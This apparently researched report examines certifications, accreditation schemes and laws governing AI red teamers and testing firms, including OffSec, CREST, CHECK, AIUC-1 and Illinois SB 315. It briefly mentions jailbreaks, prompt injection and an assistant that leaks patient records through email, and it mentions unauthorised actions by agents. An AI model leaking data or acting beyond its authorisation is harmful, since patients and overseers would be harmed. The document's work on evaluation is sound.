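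OSAI tests both AI and network skills. Candidates attack a simulated company with ten machines, two of which have no planted flaw. This is a small improvement on the OSCP, because candidates have to recognise a dead end. Judging by the point values, AI targets are worth 75 of the 100 points and conventional targets 25. The pass mark is 75, so a penetration tester who scored all 25 conventional points would still need 50 from the AI targets.

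OffSec bans AI chatbots from the OSCP exam, but it designed the OSAI exam for people who use AI throughout and warns that those who don't will find it extremely challenging. Both rules are defensible, because an exam without AI shows what the candidate can do alone, and an exam with AI is closer to how people now work. But as AI agents get better at penetration testing, passing the OSAI will depend more on the model and less on the candidate. OffSec could run leading agents through the exam without human help and set the pass mark well above their scores.

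Hack The Box claims that the COAE "separates the curious from the experts", but the launch announcement contains no evidence that holders do better at the job. The seven-day exam does leave time for slow work that a two-hour exam can't include. Hack The Box developed the preparatory course with Google, but that doesn't mean Google accepts the certificate when it hires.

The GOAA could easily mislead the hospital. Its syllabus covers deepfakes, phishing emails, malware and web attacks made with AI, and only a small part deals with getting past a model's safeguards. A holder might know how to fool a nurse by imitating a consultant's voice but never have tested an assistant like the hospital's. GIAC tells candidates that it bases the exam on the objectives of a SANS course. SANS teaches penetration testing of AI systems in a separate course, *SEC536*. GIAC announced that the two organisations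 would deliver four AI certificates by the end of 2026.

EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* is closer to the hospital's needs in subject, but less so in format. The course covers prompt injection, poisoned training data and attacks on agents. The exam lasts six hours, but 65 of its 70 questions are multiple choice, according to *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*, a course page from the training company Phoenix TS. EC-Council sets a separate pass mark for each version of the exam, ranging from 70% to 80%.

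Audit credentials are for a different job from red teaming. ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit is open to people who hold its main certificate for IT auditors or an equivalent, and a third credential, on AI risk, has had an exam since April, according to ISACA. These might help the hospital find someone to check whether a supplier keeps proper records, but they are poor evidence that the person could make a model misbehave. For software testers, ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0* now includes red teaming among the techniques for testing language models.

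Some certificates only record attendance. *BABL AI Announces New AI Test, Evaluation & Red Teaming Specialist Bootcamp* (Werner, 2026) describes a five-week, $3,000 course from BABL AI, an auditing company. The first 30 participants would get a certificate of completion, and a full certification was expected later in the year. ISC2's AI security certificate is further from launch. In July, ISC2 was still deciding who the certificate was for, and it hoped to begin trials in early 2027.

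These certificates have little outside recognition. Learn Prompting, OffSec and Hack The Box name no regulator that accepts their AI certificates. SANS advertises that GIAC's certificates map to US government job frameworks, but that claim refers to the whole range, not specifically to the AI ones. CREST launched a standard for AI testing in August, but *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that it accredits firms rather than individuals.

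The topics on these exams come almost entirely from security and machine learning, and none of the exams appears to test whether a candidate could spot the wrong dose in a referral summary. That focus is reasonable for a security certificate, but an employer who reads "AI red teamer" on a CV may assume broader expertise. The 24-hour exams are also short for some of the work, since the universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's bounty took longer than that on average.

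### What a pass is worth

A good exam can still certify mostly incompetent people if very few candidates are competent. Suppose 1,000 people take an exam that passes 80% of competent candidates and 10% of incompetent ones. If 200 of them are competent, 160 of those pass along with 80 of the other 800, so two-thirds of the people who pass are competent. If only 50 are competent, 40 of those pass along with 95 of the other 950, so about 30% of the people who pass are competent.

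In general, if a share c of candidates is competent, and the exam passes a share s of them and a share f of the others, the competent share of those who pass is

cs / (cs + (1 − c)f)

| Competent share of candidates | One attempt | Two attempts | One attempt, with f cut from 10% to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 56% | 91% |
| 5% | 30% | 21% | 68% |

The middle column assumes that everyone who fails tries again and that the attempts are independent. Retakes help some competent people who were unlucky the first time, but they help incompetent candidates more, because more of them fail and try again. Reducing false passes helps far more than reducing false failures. Even if the exam passed every competent candidate, the 30% would rise only to about 34%.

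Nobody seems to know c, the share of candidates who are already competent, for AI red teaming. It may be low, because the field is new and the certificates attract people who want to get into it. ISACA's entry requirements should raise c for audit skills, since candidates have already passed another demanding exam. OffSec and CREST let anyone enter, which is fairer to self-taught prompt hackers but leaves the exam as the only way to screen out weak candidates.

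Employers can rely more on a certificate if they consider it only after some other check. For example, a pass is much stronger evidence from a candidate who has already shown them a convincing report from earlier work than it would be from a stranger.

### The CREST exam leak

These calculations assume that candidates haven't seen the answers. In August 2020, people found files belonging to NCC Group, a British security company and CREST member, on two public file-sharing sites. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that CREST appointed an independent investigator, who interviewed 22 people and found that 25 of about 400 files contained material of concern about CREST's exams. Some were "brain dumps", in which people write down what they remember of an exam after sitting it.

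CREST concluded that NCC Group staff and candidates had twice broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements between 2012 and 2014. It imposed new security and process requirements on the company, but the breaches didn't meet its threshold for expulsion. CREST had updated the exams as a precaution, although it considered the leaked material out of date.

The investigation found no sign that any candidate had gained an advantage, as NCC Group (2021) emphasised in its response. This is only mildly reassuring. The breaches were at least six years old when the files came to light, and somebody who had read a colleague's notes in 2013 had little reason to say so. CREST also refused to publish the investigator's full report, citing confidentiality, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), so outsiders can't check how hard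 the investigator looked for an advantage. CREST drew the panel that reviewed the findings from its executive, which its members elect, so NCC Group's industry peers were judging the company, though an NCC Group director who chaired CREST's British branch had stepped aside.

A leak damages a practical exam more than a large question bank, because one machine may be worth a fifth of the marks. In the invented example, if leaked notes raised the pass rate of incompetent candidates from 10% to 30%, the share of passing candidates who are competent would fall from two-thirds to 40%. ISO's drafts require certifiers to plan for the repeated use of exam material, confirm candidates' identities and watch results for signs of cheating. But replacing practical targets is expensive, so certifiers will be tempted to reuse them.

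### Do certificates predict performance?

Published evidence on whether certification exams predict skill seems scarce. The best study would compare people's exam results with how well they later found flaws in real systems. Most of the available evidence measures opinion or hiring instead.

Immersive Labs surveyed more than 570 senior security leaders, in a study cited on a web page by NIST, the US standards agency. Almost all the leaders' organisations encouraged certificates, but only 32% of the leaders said certificates were effective at mitigating threats. The survey recorded opinions about certificates in general, and Immersive Labs has an interest in the result because it sells its own training exercises. CSET's *U.S. Demand for AI Certifications* found little data even on how many people complete AI certificates or how those people fare in the job market.

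Certificates affect who gets hired. In Infosecurity Magazine's *You're Hired! The Truth About Certifications in Cybersecurity Careers*, recruiter David Gadd says that companies increasingly use them to exclude applicants, often with software that searches CVs for keywords. But Axios' *Employers warn cyber job seekers away from certification "alphabet soup"* (2022) reports that many managers see no value in a long list of certificates. The software may therefore reject applicants whom the manager would have liked.

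This filtering makes certificates harder to study. If an employer only hires people who hold the OSCP, it never finds out how the other applicants would have done.

The best professional in Lin and colleagues' study scored more than four times as high as the worst, so there are differences in performance for an exam to predict. A certifier could give its exam to a similar group before they took part in such a study, then compare the two sets of scores. If the true correlation were 0.3, which would be modest but useful, the study would need about 85 testers for an 80% chance of detecting it. A contest organiser could get a rougher answer at almost no cost by asking entrants which certificates they hold, then comparing the results of those who made similar numbers of attempts on the same targets.

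### Contest rankings and bounty records

A record of flaws found in real systems is in some ways better evidence of skill than an exam. The targets keep changing, so nobody can memorise the answers. A company that pays a bounty has also usually decided, with its own money at stake, that the flaw was worth something, which is part of what an examiner would have to judge.

However, rankings mostly reward volume, as they seem to have done in Dziemian and colleagues' agent competition, so a high rank may only show that someone had a lot of free time. The hospital would learn more from knowing which models the person beat, how many of their reports the organisers rejected, and whether most of their wins came from one template.

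Bounty records also leave out many good testers. Someone with a full-time job or young children has less time for contests, and people who test systems under confidentiality agreements can't show their best work. A pharmacist who could catch a dangerous dose has probably never entered a contest. A prize doesn't show how someone works with a client either, because contest organisers choose the harm and set the limits in advance. A strong record is therefore good evidence for hiring someone as a prompt hacker, but not having one is only weak evidence against any candidate.

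The hospital's best option may be to write its own small exam. It could pay each shortlisted candidate to spend a day testing a copy of the assistant with a few planted flaws, including a wrong dose and a way to send data out through the mail system, and then read their reports. The exam would have the same statistical weakness as any short practical exam, but it would test the skills the job requires, and the answers wouldn't be on the internet.

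### Skill and trustworthiness

A skilled tester who copies patient records is worse than an unskilled one who finds nothing, but exams reveal little about whether a tester would do this. ISO's drafts let a certifier include a code of conduct and require it to have a procedure for withdrawing certificates, but a code works only if someone notices a breach, which took at least six years in the CREST affair. Brian Honan, a security consultant quoted by Muncaster, thinks the industry lacks ways to hold individuals, companies and certifiers accountable when they behave badly.

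Governments use security clearances for this purpose. Investigators look into a person's history, which may include their finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and officials decide whether the risk of betrayal or blackmail is low enough to trust them with secrets. The process doesn't test whether someone can attack a language model. People generally can't apply without sponsorship from an employer or government body, and many foreigners and people with unconventional lives are shut out. For example, one prompt hacker in Inie and colleagues' study did inventory at a cannabis farm, which might have made it hard to get an American clearance.

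AI developers can run a lighter version of a security clearance, called verified access. The developer checks who someone is, where they work and what they want to do, then gives them a model with fewer restrictions. This lets a biologist or security tester do legitimate work that the ordinary product would refuse. If the account is misused, the developer knows whom to hold responsible and can cut off access at once, which is much faster than revoking a clearance. But a real name and a genuine employer are weak evidence of good intentions and no evidence of skill, so verified access is not a qualification.

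How much a client must trust a tester depends partly on how the client sets up the job. The hospital can fill its test copy of the assistant with invented patients and block mail to real addresses. It would then need to trust the tester only with the list of flaws, at least until it had fixed them. Testing a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens may still require government-vetted testers, because the answers themselves could do harm.

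## Accrediting testing firms and laboratories

The hospital can set an exam for a few people it is thinking of hiring. If it uses a testing firm instead, it may not know who will do the work until it has signed the contract, and those people may have left by the next test. Accreditation bodies therefore check how a firm chooses, trains and supervises its testers, and review samples of their work.

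### From standard to report

Anyone who relies on an accredited firm's report is trusting several organisations at once. For example, the *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) from UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, lists the accounting and consulting firm KPMG as accredited to test the security of IT products and systems. UKAS assessed KPMG against ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories that ISO publishes jointly with its counterpart for electrical standards. A customer who receives a KPMG report on its product may know nothing about KPMG's testers, but can rely on UKAS having checked them. Foreign accreditation bodies in turn review UKAS.

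The accreditation covers only the kinds of test on KPMG's schedule. These are security tests, so the accreditation would not support a KPMG report on whether an assistant gives correct doses. A hospital should therefore read a firm's schedule before relying on the accreditation logo. UKAS (2026) also requires accredited organisations to follow the current edition of every UKAS publication relevant to their accreditation.

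### What an assessor examines

An assessor visiting the firm that wants to test the hospital's assistant would probably start with the staff records. For each type of work, the firm should have written down what a tester needs to know, how it checked that a given person knows it, and who authorised that person to work unsupervised. Some fields have a shared minimum. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 19896-2:2026* (2026), for example, sets out the knowledge and skills required of people who test encryption modules under one international scheme. AI red teaming seems to lack an equivalent, so the assessor has to judge whether the firm's own definition of a competent tester is adequate.

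The assessor then asks whether the firm's methods work. If the firm uses a language model to decide which answers are harmful, it should be able to show how often the model's decisions match a pharmacist's. The assessor would also ask who can open transcripts containing patient details and when the firm deletes them. To judge impartiality, the assessor would look at who owns the firm, what else it sells to its clients, and whether anyone's bonus depends on keeping a client happy. To review how the firm handles complaints, the assessor can pick an old one and check whether somebody outside the original team investigated it.

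Paperwork can look good when the testing is poor, so assessors also look at actual work. They can read past reports, but a small sample will often miss a problem. If 5% of a firm's reports are seriously deficient, an assessor who reads ten at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Reading 30 raises this to about 79%. Assessors can also watch a test in progress, though a firm that expects a visit will probably assign its best people.

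Laboratories in other fields take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. An AI version could give several firms identical copies of a hospital assistant with planted flaws. If a firm found a route out through the mail system but missed an incorrect drug dose, the firm and its accreditor would learn that the firm needed a pharmacist. The organiser would need to plant new flaws for each test, just as certifiers need new exam questions.

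### Three standards that could apply to AI

| Standard | Organisations it covers | What those organisations issue |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The result of a defined test or measurement |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A judgement on whether something meets requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | A certificate about how an organisation manages its AI |

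ISO/IEC 17025 suits tests that another laboratory could repeat, such as sending the hospital's assistant the same hostile email 40 times. The standard requires laboratories to evaluate the uncertainty in their measurements. If the assistant leaks a record in 12 of the 40 attempts, the 95% interval around the success rate runs from roughly 18% to 45%. That interval covers random variation between attempts with the same email, but not the chance that a better attacker would have written one that worked every time, which is usually what the client most wants to know. The standard therefore suits rerunning known attacks better than finding new ones.

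Inspection leaves more room for professional judgement than testing does. An inspector might look at the assistant's permissions and conclude that it has more access than a ward needs, without running any attacks. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 also sorts inspection bodies by independence. Type A bodies have no ties to what they inspect, type B bodies inspect only for their own parent organisation, and type C bodies may belong to a company that designs or supplies the product, provided inspection is kept separate from that work. A developer's internal red team would be roughly type B. Labels like these would be useful on AI test reports, where "independent" has no fixed meaning.

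ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to organisations that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews through which a company runs its AI work. An auditor might check that the assistant's supplier has assessed the risks, put someone in charge of them and kept records of its decisions, but doesn't have to attack the assistant. Zeltser, a security executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO 42001 targets the management system rather than the agent's behaviour.

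ISO/IEC 42006 is thus only indirectly connected to an assistant's safety. An accreditation body checks the certifier, the certifier checks the supplier's procedures, and those procedures require someone to test the assistant. Even if they all do a decent job, the assistant may still send a patient's record to a stranger because the tester never thought of that attack. However, a good red team report covers only the version tested, so the hospital can learn little from it about whether the supplier will test the next one. A management-system audit can help the hospital judge that.

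### CREST's Security Testing of AI accreditation

CREST's Security Testing of AI accreditation, which opened on 25 August 2026, is the scheme closest to the hospital's needs. Any cybersecurity firm can apply, whether or not it is a CREST member, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. But the firm must already hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for both together. This requirement gives buyers some assurance about the conventional security testing, but a small company of excellent prompt hackers or a clinical safety consultancy would also have to qualify as a penetration testing firm.

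Tarre reports that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its practitioners, its methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. Under the standard, the model is one part of the target, and testing should also cover the data the model retrieves, its memory, its plugins, and any other systems its output affects.

The accreditation covers security, and neither Tarre nor Compare the Cloud mentions any requirement for expertise in the field where harm would occur. An accredited firm could test a mail system very well without ever checking whether a dose is correct. Neither source mentions a practical trial with planted flaws either, so it is hard to tell how far an applicant could get on good documents alone.

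CREST also wrote the standard it assesses firms against, and many applicants will be its own members. UKAS, by contrast, accredited KPMG against an ISO standard. CREST's arrangement lets it respond more quickly to a new technology, but leaves fewer outsiders able to notice if the requirements are too easy.

CREST has another, confusingly similar AI accreditation for firms that use AI in their own penetration testing, for example to scan a network or draft a report. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, says it consists of requirements on responsible use of AI across the company and an annex on AI in penetration tests. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) names the first ten firms to receive it, including ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC and Packetlabs. These firms have satisfied CREST about how they govern their own AI tools. The accreditation is not evidence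 that they are good at attacking a client's AI system, though some of them may be.

CREST opened applications on 28 July and named the first ten accredited firms on 3 September. More than 50 members had already started the process by the launch, so some had probably prepared well in advance. Still, just over five weeks is too short to watch a firm carry out several full engagements. CREST's chief executive said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that the accreditation ties into CREST's complaints and disciplinary process, so it can act later against firms that fall short.

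Buyers can also mistake a firm that is working towards accreditation for one that has it. CREST runs the Pathway and Pathway+ schemes for companies that may not yet meet the full criteria, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*.

### How CHECK controls its testers

CHECK, the British government's penetration testing scheme, is much stricter about individuals. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every team leader to hold a security testing title at "Principal" level from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Other team members need the lower "Practitioner" title. Until November 2024 the NCSC relied on approved exams, but passing one is no longer enough by itself. Everyone on the team also needs security clearance.

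Each company has to name a technical lead who checks testers' applications before they go to the NCSC. The lead must also ensure that every tester has a suitable training plan, which may include a mentor for inexperienced testers. Only people registered with the NCSC can join a test team, and none of them may do CHECK work for two companies at once. These rules prevent a firm from using its best people to win a contract and then giving the work to unregistered freelancers.

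The rules also require the testing company to tell a customer when the test it has asked for won't reveal how vulnerable its system is, and to suggest something better. If the customer insists, the company can still run the test, but the report must record both the advice and the customer's decision. If a system is too critical to attack, the testers have to assess it some other way, such as by checking its software versions for known flaws. Running automated scanners without interpreting the results properly doesn't meet the standard.

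The report must list any restrictions the customer imposed and explain any reduction in a flaw's severity rating. The company's contract must also allow it to give the NCSC a copy. This may be the scheme's most useful rule, because it lets a technically competent reader who isn't paying for the test check the work. The technical lead must act on the NCSC's comments, and the company reports on its CHECK business every year.

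These rules are sensible, but the standard contains no data on whether CHECK teams find more flaws than other testers do. It would also need changes to work for AI. Its detailed annexes cover networks and web applications but not language models. A CHECK team must have the right mix of expertise for the system, yet every member must hold a title in security testing, so the hospital's pharmacist couldn't join a team under similar rules. A scheme for AI would need a separate way to register domain experts, perhaps by accepting their existing professional licence and giving them a little training in testing.

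### Microsoft's assessors and GCC High

CHECK customers still choose which company to hire. Cloud providers also choose their assessors under FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. The provider pays a third-party assessor to examine the service against federal requirements, and FedRAMP's own reviewers then look at the results.

ProPublica investigated how this worked for GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. Microsoft hired Coalfire as its assessor and later replaced it with Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted that getting the information they needed from Microsoft was "difficult to impossible." The ProPublica reporter wrote in a later summary that both firms had recommended the product anyway.

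They could raise the problem privately because FedRAMP had set up a back channel and encouraged assessors to use it for concerns they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in their official reports. FedRAMP learned about the missing information this way, but a government department that read only the official assessment would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Kratos stands by its assessment and denies the reviewer's account, and Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. The agency that runs FedRAMP says the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. The case against the two firms therefore depends heavily on one former official. The back channel is harder to dismiss, because FedRAMP would hardly have needed it if it had expected candid reports from assessors about the companies paying them. Kratos also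 had future work from Microsoft to consider, since Microsoft told ProPublica that it had enlisted the firm both to guide it through the initial approval and to carry out annual assessments afterwards.

Client choice was only one cause of the failure. FedRAMP's own reviewers, whom Microsoft didn't pay, spent years asking for diagrams of how GCC High encrypted data in transit and never got the detail they wanted. Microsoft says no standard for such diagrams existed and that it supplied comprehensive documentation. By late 2024 many agencies were already using the product, and FedRAMP approved it largely for that reason, with a warning to buyers.

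The assessors apparently knew that they lacked information, so better training wouldn't have solved this problem. Having someone else appoint them might have helped a little more. A study for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes a type of accreditation in which regulators typically appoint the assessor. Such an assessor could write "we were unable to complete this assessment" without losing a customer, but would still need either the power to demand documents or a regulator willing to reject the product.

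The hospital is in a better position when it hires a red team to test its own assistant, because it will suffer if the team misses something. It should be more careful when a supplier offers a favourable report from a firm the supplier chose. One easy precaution is to ask the firm in writing what information it requested but didn't receive.

### Accountants and quarterly tests

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with a certificate called AIUC-1. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

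In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems against the AICPA's criteria (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). The accountant might check, for example, that the organisation promptly disables the passwords of employees who leave. The AICPA is revising the criteria and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

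AIUC-1 covers risks outside SOC 2, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions by an agent. Zeltser says it has more than 50 controls. An auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC does the technical testing. Sensiba, an auditing firm provisionally approved for this work, says that the auditor reviews code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it is certified.

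AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. If a supplier introduced a flaw at a random point in the year, the next quarterly test would come about six and a half weeks later on average, compared with six months for an annual test. That is a real improvement for products that change as often as AI agents do, assuming the tests can detect the flaw.

The weakness is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC also works with the supplier to find and fix gaps before certification. ISO's general standard for bodies that certify management systems forbids them from offering consultancy on those systems, because they would be judging their own advice. Schellman, the first AIUC-1 auditor, says that an outside body, ANAB, accredited it to certify companies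 against ISO 42001. But AIUC itself approved Schellman for AIUC-1.

Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. The strength of that incentive depends on the size of the policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIUC would earn $100,000 in fees and premiums from a weak agent that has a 5% chance of causing a claim. If the policy pays out at most $1 million, the expected cost is no more than $50,000, so AIUC would still profit from certifying the agent. With a $5 million policy, the expected cost could reach $250,000, and AIUC would do better to refuse. The incentive is also weaker if another insurer bears most of the loss or the policy doesn't cover the harm.

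Bringing in accountants helps with part of this, because they need a licence, which they can lose, and have long-standing rules on independence. But clients choose their SOC 2 auditors too, and Zeltser says that firms promising "fast and easy" examinations have damaged the credibility of SOC reports. Accountants also aren't trained to break language models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. She has a commercial interest, since Schellman sells this kind of assessment, but her point is consistent with most of the evidence on red teams.

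A certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to submit and with which tools. The hospital's supplier could get a certificate for a version of the assistant that reads email but can't send it, then sell the hospital one that does both. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. KPMG got AIUC-1 certification for an agent that interviews KPMG staff, and one of the firm's officials told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but didn't eliminate risk.

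## What laws and official commitments require of evaluators

AIUC-1 certification is voluntary for companies that sell AI agents, as is CREST accreditation for firms that test AI systems. But an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The EU and the White House have also published texts that call for outside evaluators, though with less legal force. All of these texts let developers choose their own evaluators, but they limit that choice in very different ways.

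### "Demonstrated competence" in Illinois

The Illinois law, SB 315, applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires their auditor to have "demonstrated competence" for the job, and says that this includes having hired or contracted people who are technically expert in the safety of such models.

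Read literally, the second part tests a firm's hiring history. An accounting firm that once paid two safety researchers to advise on another client's audit would have the required experience, even if neither researcher worked on the new audit. Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter rule in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, saying that the auditor itself must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A court might agree with them, since a firm with nobody who understood the models would struggle to demonstrate competence. But the Act names no degree, exam, licence or minimum length of experience.

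The developer decides first whether a firm qualifies, because it does the hiring. The Act doesn't require the state to approve or register auditors, as the NCSC does for CHECK testers. If a developer hired an obviously unqualified firm, the Illinois Attorney General could sue the developer for failing to get the required audit. Nobody else can sue under the Act. A judge might therefore rule on an auditor's competence, but only after the audit. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

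Publicity may do more to discourage bad choices. The auditor's report must list the people who worked on the audit, describe their methods and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact only for certain reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must explain why. Anyone could look up the names and see whether the team that assessed a company's biological safeguards included a biologist.

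The Act also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the auditor's fee depend on the results. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped to design, or limit how many years in a row a developer can hire the same firm. Even with this year's fee guaranteed, an auditor hoping for next year's contract would have the same reason to go easy on its client that Kratos had with Microsoft.

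### Checking promises

An Illinois audit checks compliance, and the law doesn't require the auditor or anyone else to carry out a red-team exercise. Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has done so and has met its other duties under the same part of the Act, such as publishing a report when it releases a new model.

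The audit can therefore be only as demanding as the framework. If one developer promises 200 hours of testing by outside biologists and delivers 150, its auditor should report a deviation. If a second developer promises to "consider external testing where appropriate", considers it and does none, its auditor could find that it complied, even though the first developer's model had far more testing.

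The auditor's access is also better suited to reviewing documents than to attacking models. The Act gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It doesn't mention access to the models. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

Even so, an auditor may need to know a lot about red teaming. If a framework commits a developer to thorough testing for jailbreaks, someone has to judge whether an afternoon of manual prompting is enough. An accountant could confirm that the test took place and that a manager signed the results, but probably couldn't tell that the testers' methods were too weak to find anything without help from someone who had attacked models before.

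The audit's subject also limits which experts are useful. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, and only if the model contributes in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. An auditor might need a virologist or a network specialist to assess such risks, but wouldn't need the hospital's pharmacist. A wrong dose in one patient's referral letter falls well outside the definition, so the hospital would learn almost nothing about that danger from a clean audit of the company that built the underlying model.

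### Are there enough auditors?

Legislators considered whether anyone could do these audits. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, was comfortable keeping the audit requirement. He pointed to a "developing robust ecosystem of these small boutique firms" and to large international accounting firms. He based this on conversations with House legal staff and research by a working group of lawmakers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will both have to hire auditors, supported the bill. It passed the House 110 to 0.

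A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" when no national standards or certifications existed. The Act does require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those standards are well developed for financial accounts, but they don't specify how many attacks a biological safeguard should withstand.

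In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects the competence and independence rules to shrink the pool of candidates significantly in the short term. It notes that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. It advises developers to start looking now, including among firms that do cybersecurity audits and SOC 2 examinations.

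Who is right depends on how strictly people read "demonstrated competence". Few companies meet both the computing and revenue thresholds, so there won't be many audits to staff. If an accounting firm can qualify by contracting a few researchers, Didech is probably right that every developer will find somebody to sign its report. If the audit team needs people who can tell whether a developer's own red teaming was any good, auditors will have to compete for them with developers, government institutes and testing companies. Irwin's reporting on the shortage of skilled auditors suggests they would have trouble hiring them. Neither side seems to have published a count of firms that meet even the looser standard.

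### Descriptions in California and New York

Illinois based its law on California's, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both of those laws require much less of evaluators than the Illinois law does. According to Latham & Watkins, large developers in both states must describe the role outsiders play in assessing catastrophic risks and checking that safeguards work. Neither state requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

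A developer can fulfill a duty to describe its testing without showing that the testers were competent. One that truthfully reported a weekend event with volunteers would probably comply with this provision, as would one that truthfully reported a six-week contract with virologists and network specialists.

Descriptions can still be useful if they are specific. Outsiders can judge a developer's choice of evaluators if it names them and gives their professions, hours and level of access, but not if it writes only that it "works with leading experts". Illinois kept the duty to describe alongside its audit requirement. Large developers there must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved each time they release a new frontier model, which at least makes it harder to hide that no such evaluators were involved.

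### Qualifications in the EU's code

The EU has come closest to writing a job description for a red teamer. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) include one appendix on the teams that evaluate models and another on outside evaluators. The evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. The code treats any of the following as a sign that someone has relevant expertise:

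- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having developed a peer-reviewed or widely used method for evaluating models for that risk
- three years of applied work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

These are indications, so a developer can argue that someone without any of them is still qualified. A virologist or an experienced penetration tester would easily qualify under the list. A prompt hacker would have to argue that a competition record counts as equivalent experience, which seems reasonable but might not succeed. Ren and colleagues found that many red teamers are new to the job, so the allowance for new fields matters a good deal.

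The three signs on the list measure a person's background and don't show whether they can find a flaw in a model. A biologist with a doctorate who gives up after two refusals would meet the list's criteria. RAND's cell of jailbreakers would have failed them on biology, despite their high score. Requiring a team to combine two kinds of knowledge is easier to defend, because it reduces the chance that everyone will miss the same thing.

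Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they assess, skill and experience in evaluating models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect confidential commercial information. The developer chooses them and explains the choice in its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The AI Office can then question an evaluator's qualifications, but it doesn't license evaluators.

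*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarises two situations in which a developer can do without outside evaluators. One is when the developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply with the code. This comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, but models with similar scores may differ greatly in how easily people can jailbreak them.

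The other exemption applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. This is sensible while skilled people are scarce, but a developer that sets a very high standard for evaluators is more likely to find that nobody meets it, and could then end up with no outside evaluation. The code does require developers to search early and to account for the extra uncertainty if the search fails.

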